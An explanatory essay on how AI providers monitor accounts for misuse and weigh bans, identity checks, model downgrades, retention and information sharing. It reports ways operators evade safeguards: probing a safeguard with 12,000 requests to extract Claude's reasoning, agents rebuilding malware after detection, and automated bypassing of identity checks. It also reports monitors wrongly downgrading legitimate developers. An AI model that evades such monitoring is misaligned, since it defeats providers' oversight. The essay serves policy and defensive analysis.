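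An operator can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on private computers where no provider sees the requests. This option limits how much monitoring can achieve. Suppose an extortion campaign would earn $50,000 after expenses with the best monitored model and $30,000 with an open-weight one. Monitoring can then reduce the criminal's profit by at most $20,000, because a larger loss would make the criminal switch to the open-weight model. That maximum shrinks as open-weight models catch up with monitored ones. Anthropic argues that distillation worsens this problem, because a company that copies a model's abilities and publishes the result gives attackers a version without the original safeguards.

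The number of malicious accounts a provider finds would fall if attackers gave up, but also if they hid better or went to a competitor. A provider that judged its monitoring by that number could not tell which had happened. Sharing records with other providers would reveal some of the moves between companies, but not moves to models run on private computers.

### Does monitoring fail once operators know the rules?

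There is a good case for pessimism about monitoring. Dalvi and colleagues' ordinary filter missed a fifth of the spam at first, and all of it once the spammer added a few extra words. AI also makes adaptation easier. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, which led Anthropic to write that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders". Attackers used to need skilled labour to respond to each new detection, and now they may need some computing time instead. Anthropic adds that attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory", but it does not publish a comparison of how long each side takes.

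On a more optimistic view, monitoring can succeed without catching everyone by making misuse slower and more expensive. ZeroAccess never regained its former size, and Zhipu abandoned its preferred target. Operators who adapt can also create new evidence, such as the cluster of trades just below 1,000 dollars or Alibaba's sudden move between pools.

The optimistic view is more plausible for large campaigns than for small ones. Suppose each account costs $20 to set up. Lowering the per-account limit from 2,000 requests a day to 200 adds $9,000 to the cost of the million-request campaign. An intrusion team that needs only 10,000 requests over the same ten days would have to use five accounts instead of one, and the extra $80 would not deter any extortion group.

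A volume limit can still be useful against distillation when everyone knows it, because the operator still needs the answers and has to use more accounts or take more time to get them. A known limit is almost useless against a small intrusion team. An effective countermeasure would have to take away something the team cannot easily replace, such as a verified identity or access to a much better model. Even a verified identity may be too easy to replace. GTG-50020 ran an automated process that got past identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces and stored the verified accounts for later use.

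### Secret rules

Keeping rules secret may make them harder to get around, at least for a while, and the Danish bank's data are consistent with this. But Hardt and colleagues write that "Secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules can leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Jensen and colleagues point to bank employees who helped criminals launder money as a reason not to rely too heavily on secret limits.

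AI companies have already seen operators use a safeguard's decisions to learn how to evade it. One lab that was trying to extract Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. That lab was testing a safeguard on the model's answers. Operators would probably learn a rule about account behaviour more slowly, because a ban may come days after the behaviour that caused it, though the delay also gives them more time to act.

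Keeping detection rules secret can hurt honest users more than experienced operators. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to estimate an unpublished rule from the data they can observe. A reseller that has lost thousands of accounts has a lot of data about what triggers a ban, while a start-up with one account has none and may cross a limit it would have respected if it had known about it.

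*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows that hiding a rule can increase the decision-maker's mistakes. In the paper's model, people cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, where γ is between 0 and 1. People may then change their behaviour to suit rules that no longer apply, which makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn to classify them correctly. In some of the worst cases, the number of mistakes grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

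This result is a warning to AI providers rather than a prediction. In the model, a perfect rule exists and the decision-maker learns the right answer after every decision, but a provider rarely finds out whether an account it left alone was malicious.

Secrecy also makes it hard to hold a provider to account. A customer told only of "suspicious activity" cannot show that the activity was a product launch. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kinds of data a detector uses and its measured error rates, but show the exact thresholds only to independent experts. Knowing that volume matters helps an attacker much less than knowing the exact limit. Google did something close to this when it showed Tuzhilin how its click filters worked.

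### Random checks

Random checks remain useful when operators know about them. Suppose a provider picks 1,000 of its million accounts at random each day for a careful review. Over ten days, each account has about a 1 percent chance of selection, however little it does. An operator cannot reduce this risk by splitting the work among more accounts. Using 500 accounts instead of 50 would raise the chance that reviewers look at one of them from 39 to 99 percent. If the provider picked busy accounts more often, it would lose much of this advantage.

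Reviewers may not recognise every malicious account they see. If they identified 30 percent of them, the chances of discovery would be about 14 and 78 percent. The checks are also expensive. At half an hour each, 1,000 reviews a day would occupy more than 60 full-time analysts, and if 100 of the million accounts were malicious, the analysts would come across one about every ten days. A language model could do the first reading for much less, but it would make more mistakes.

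The best argument for random checks may be that they find accounts the detector has missed. A provider that investigates only flagged accounts learns nothing about the others. Reviewing a random sample lets it estimate how common misuse is and what share of it the detector catches, although a useful estimate would take many reviews because misuse is so rare.

These random checks raise a different accountability problem because they involve reading the work of customers who have done nothing unusual, but a provider can explain the procedure honestly without helping anyone avoid it. Random punishment would be much harder to defend. If two customers behave identically and a random threshold gets only one of them banned, the other's account is good evidence that the ban was arbitrary. It is fairer to select accounts for review at random and ban customers only on the evidence.

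### Retraining

A provider can also retrain its detector as operators change their behaviour. The spam experiment suggests keeping old examples in the training data, since a trick becomes useful again once the filter stops catching it. Retraining also depends on new confirmed cases, which come mostly from operators the provider has caught. A detector trained on these cases may get better at finding careless operators but still miss careful ones.

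Honest customers also change their behaviour, for instance when they upgrade to a new model. A detector that adapts slowly will flag them, but one that adapts quickly may learn to accept an attacker who increases activity gradually.

Each new version of the detector makes the old error rates less reliable, so the provider has to measure them again. A customer may also appeal a ban that was based on a version no longer in use. To review that appeal properly, the provider has to keep the old version, its threshold and the data it used about the account. Otherwise the reviewer can only check how the current detector classifies the customer, which does not settle whether the original ban was justified.

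## What happens after an account is flagged

Besides banning a suspicious account, a provider can watch it more closely, slow it down or ask who owns it. Weaker evidence can justify these responses because they do less harm to an honest user than a ban would.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost to a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | One weak sign, such as an unfamiliar network | Some privacy, usually without the user knowing |
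| Slower service | Several weak signs | Waiting time |
| Weaker model | A risky request, or a run of them | Worse results |
| Identity check | A small but real chance of malice | A passport scan and perhaps a face scan |
| Human review of text | A classifier hit or a strong lead from metadata | A stranger reads confidential work |
| Suspension | Signs of serious harm in progress | Days of lost work, sometimes for a whole company |
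| Ban | Misuse that a reviewer has confirmed | The account and whatever depends on it |
| Notice to victims or police | Specific facts about a target or a crime | Possibly a criminal investigation |

### Slower answers and weaker models

OpenAI runs an extra automated check when a request or response looks risky, or when an account has recently sent many requests about hacking or biology that OpenAI's systems scored as potentially risky. In the second case, the check can delay all of the account's requests, whatever their subject, until the account's recent activity looks safer. OpenAI tells users that seeing a notice about the check does not mean it has found a violation.

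Although this response depends on an account's behaviour over time, it measures that behaviour by counting classifier hits. This can penalise honest people whose work often triggers the classifier by mistake. Suppose the extra checks start after five hits in a week, and two honest developers each send 1,000 requests that week. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 requests from a developer who builds web pages, that developer has about a 0.4 percent chance of reaching five hits. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100 from a developer who writes login software, the chance is about 97 percent.

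In early 2026 OpenAI responded to flagged activity by moving requests to a weaker model. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, it warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its monitors might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it calibrated them. A week later, in *Ask HN* (2026), a user of the forum Hacker News posted a log in which the older GPT-5.2 had answered a request instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The user had investigated because the tool had become slower and felt different, and later reported that the switching had returned even after an identity check.

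A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, relays a notice that users must verify themselves to regain access and that notifications will be added. The notice doesn't include the number of affected users. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, cites dozens of complaints, including from a developer tidying up a user interface and someone in a machine-learning competition. These complaints show what kinds of mistakes happened, but an error rate can't be calculated from them. Vaughan reports that by late April the product displayed a notice when it switched models, though repeated flags could still move all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2.

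OpenAI now says Codex's extra-check system will not switch users to another model without telling them. The user can wait for the check or choose to retry with a faster, less capable model. This is a clear improvement, because a programmer who doesn't know about a downgrade may waste hours looking for the fault in their own code, and a company's records may name the wrong model.

Anthropic also uses a weaker model as a fallback. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites the company's figure that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in under 5 percent of sessions because of questions about hacking, biology or chemistry. Some of those questions were presumably harmful, so this is not a false-positive rate. A fallback is less effective against an intrusion split into small jobs, since a weaker model can still run a network scan or test a password.

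### Asking for identification

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may have to prove who they are when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety reasons. They need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies or digital IDs. Persona, a verification company, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

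A privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 extended these checks to some suspicious accounts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Anthropic said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts it had flagged for possible violations. The Miami Herald reports that these accounts were not banned and that Anthropic describes the check as a way to appeal the flag. The policy covers only consumer accounts.

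An honest user with a passport can complete the identity check in a few minutes, but it can include a scan of their face geometry, which Illinois law protects as biometric data. If that data is stolen, the user can't replace it as they could a password. Someone who has only a digital ID, or who has good reason to stay anonymous, may be unable to pass.

The result of a passport check is also easy to over-interpret, because it identifies the account holder but doesn't show how the account has been used. If a thief has stolen a company's API key, the company can honestly pass the check while the thief keeps using the key. The extortion group GTG-50020 already had an automated way to bypass identity checks on other services.

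### Verified access for security work

Providers also verify people before anything looks wrong. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the safeguards against hacking for approved users, in three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking reported vulnerabilities. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
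- Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and the target of two weeks is slipping because of high demand.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

In a letter to a member of the programme, posted by Fintable (2026), Anthropic writes that approved users may still run into false alarms and can report them through a special form. Anthropic will block ransomware development whether or not the user is approved.

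OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak Access (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), has levels named Blue and Red. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individual members who use its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security. This is sensible because an account with relaxed safeguards is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one.

Verifying legitimate security workers can make the remaining accounts that look like security work more likely to be malicious. In the earlier example, 100 of a million accounts were malicious and 5,000 belonged to legitimate security workers. Suppose 4,000 of those workers get verified, no attackers do, and the provider monitors the verified group separately. About 1 in 10,000 of the remaining 996,000 accounts is still malicious. But if all the attackers' accounts look like security work, the malicious share of unverified accounts that look that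 way rises from 2 percent to 9 percent.

The effect on flagged accounts is larger. The two-stage detector in that example flagged about 84 attackers and wrongly flagged 800 security workers, so about 9 percent of the flagged accounts doing security work were malicious. With only 1,000 unverified security workers left, it would wrongly flag 160, and the malicious share would rise to 34 percent. Under the invented figures used earlier, a ban became worthwhile at about 14 percent. An unverified researcher could therefore go from being asked for a passport to being banned because other security workers got verified, even if the researcher's own behaviour stayed the same.

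Who can sign up therefore matters. An independent researcher can get Defense Access from Anthropic, which includes bug bounty work, but an individual can't get Red Team Access to write exploits. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it was recently credited, in its own name, with finding a published vulnerability. A small firm without that or a similar credential needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates, neither of which a talented newcomer working alone would have.

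A provider can soften this by treating a lack of verification as missing information instead of a warning sign. It should also keep monitoring verified accounts. If 10 of the 100 attackers got in with stolen or rented identities, about 1 in 400 verified accounts would be malicious, 25 times the overall rate. Anthropic requires data retention for members, with some exceptions for internal use, and can withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

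### Review, suspension and bans

If metadata raises a suspicion, reading the text is usually the best way to settle it. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no Anthropic employee can by default read the stored conversations from the company's strongest models. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read the conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

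Anthropic has announced a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that would leave the review of flagged activity to the customer, and plans to roll it out in phases from autumn 2026. Automated systems would examine a rolling window of the customer's traffic and send flags to the customer's own staff. Banks and law firms asked for this because they have strict rules about who may see certain documents. It should work well against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, since the customer wants to catch both, but it would work badly if the customer were the attacker. A provider therefore has to be careful about which companies it lets review themselves.

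OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporarily revoking access to its cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a company gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation, so a software company with 500 users could lose service for all of them because of one. The identifiers limit how many people lose access, but they also give OpenAI a record of each person's activity.

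Under its process for GPT-5, OpenAI sends an organisation an error and a warning email after repeated high-risk requests, and usually waits seven days before ending access. An honest company can use that week to find the cause, but an attacker who needs only three hours would finish before losing access. A provider therefore also needs to be able to suspend an account first and review it afterwards, which is fair only if the review is quick. OpenAI's restrictions on its cyber models last seven days, and a user who needs access sooner has to contact support.

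A ban should require more evidence than a suspension, because it has no end date and few banned users appeal. If the activity comes from a stolen API key, replacing the key is enough.

### Telling victims and the police

A provider needs little evidence to warn a customer that their account may have been hijacked. If the provider is wrong, the customer changes a key unnecessarily. Warning the target of an intrusion is harder, because metadata alone does not identify the target.

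During the GTG-1002 investigation, Anthropic notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. In the cases it published in September 2026, it again shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. The standard ought to be high for a report that names a suspect, because a provider can quickly restore a banned account but cannot take back a name it has given to the police.

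### What zero retention leaves behind

The choice between these responses also depends on what text the provider still has.

| Arrangement | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, by default | OpenAI keeps it for up to 30 days in most cases |
| OpenAI, zero retention | OpenAI keeps none, except images that may show child sexual abuse |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep and read what its classifiers flag |
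| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing with zero retention | It stays in storage the customer controls, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of an alert |
| Anthropic's strongest models, by default | Anthropic keeps it for 30 days, or longer if flagged |
| The same models on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | It stays with the cloud company |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, once available | The customer can keep it in its own cloud account |

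OpenAI uses Safety Retention only when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and tells the customer in advance. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrides older zero-retention agreements, though some eligible customers can use Fable without retention. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support human review of safety flags, so Anthropic limits its verification programme there to organisations exempt from retention.

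All of these are promises about content. A provider can keep billing records, login addresses and request times under any of them, so "zero retention" can sound more private than it is.

The best-known evidence of what such records reveal comes from a study of telephone records. In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University studied records of 823 volunteers' calls and texts, but not their content. They inferred that one person had an irregular heartbeat, based on calls with cardiologists and a hotline for a heart monitor. They also inferred that someone else owned a semi-automatic rifle, based on calls to a gun dealer and a manufacturer's support line.

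Those inferences depended on knowing whom people called. Request times and token counts contain nothing similar, although they show when someone works, sleeps or goes on holiday. The closest equivalent of a phone number is a tool name. An account that starts calling a tool named after a bankruptcy court's filing system reveals a good deal about its user, even if nobody reads the prompts. The eavesdropping experiments found that packet sizes and timing alone can also expose a conversation's topic. Providers that monitor metadata for security should therefore limit who can search it and how long they keep it, as they would with text.

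### Can a metadata flag be explained?

The main European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

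A delay of a few seconds is unlikely to count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR, but losing an account that someone needs to earn a living might. The rule covers only fully automated decisions, so a provider can avoid it by having a person decide, as long as that person properly considers the case and doesn't just click "approve". Article 22 protects individuals, so a suspended company can't rely on it for itself. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

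The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit score, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the person can understand, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the person's right to the information. An AI provider could probably describe the kinds of behaviour behind a ban without publishing its thresholds.

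Some metadata flags are easy to explain. "Your account ran 40 sessions at once from a hosting company you had never used" is clearer than a classifier score, and the customer can respond with evidence such as a launch announcement or a contract for a penetration test. Customers who get no explanation have to guess why they were flagged. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who reported doing only ordinary web development could think of just one unusual project, an editor for web pages.

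Flags based on links between accounts are much harder to explain. If the provider suspects Anna because she shares a payment card with Ben, telling her so reveals something about Ben. And if the link is just a shared proxy she has never heard of, she can't disprove the connection.

Even a clear explanation of why an account was flagged may not settle an appeal. A customer flagged for running software all night may have done so for a legitimate purpose, so someone has to examine the work itself. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI lets customers investigate alerts in their own systems and choose to share relevant material when they appeal. This works well for a bank that logs everything, but a student has nothing to send if nobody kept the text.

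Metadata alone is a reasonable basis for closer logging, an identity check or a request to see the user's work, but a poor basis for permanently banning an account for hacking. Bans for resale or fake accounts are different, because sign-up and payment records can show the violation directly.

### When providers share their suspicions

An operator banned by one provider can move to another, so providers have good reason to warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. US agencies have since urged AI companies to compare their records of distillation campaigns.

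The effect of sharing information about a flagged account depends heavily on the type of information. A hash of a malicious program identifies that program and little else. An IP address may belong to a family whose home connection a proxy network is using, and next month it may belong to someone else. A customer's name identifies the same person wherever it is shared.

Suppose three providers each wrongly ban 1 in 1,000 honest customers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three ban the same customer is one in a billion. If each copies the others' bans, one mistake is enough, and about 3 in 1,000 honest customers lose access to all three. Real mistakes are not independent, because a penetration tester may look suspicious to all three providers, but copying still makes the problem much worse.

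Providers that share warnings about customers can count the same evidence twice. For example, provider B might ban a customer because of a tip from provider A, and A might later treat B's ban as independent confirmation. Each shared record should therefore include where the suspicion came from, what kind of evidence supports it and when it expires. The receiving provider should investigate the customer itself and act only on what it finds in its own records. If A later reverses its ban, it has to tell every provider it warned, or the customer will have to appeal separately to each one.
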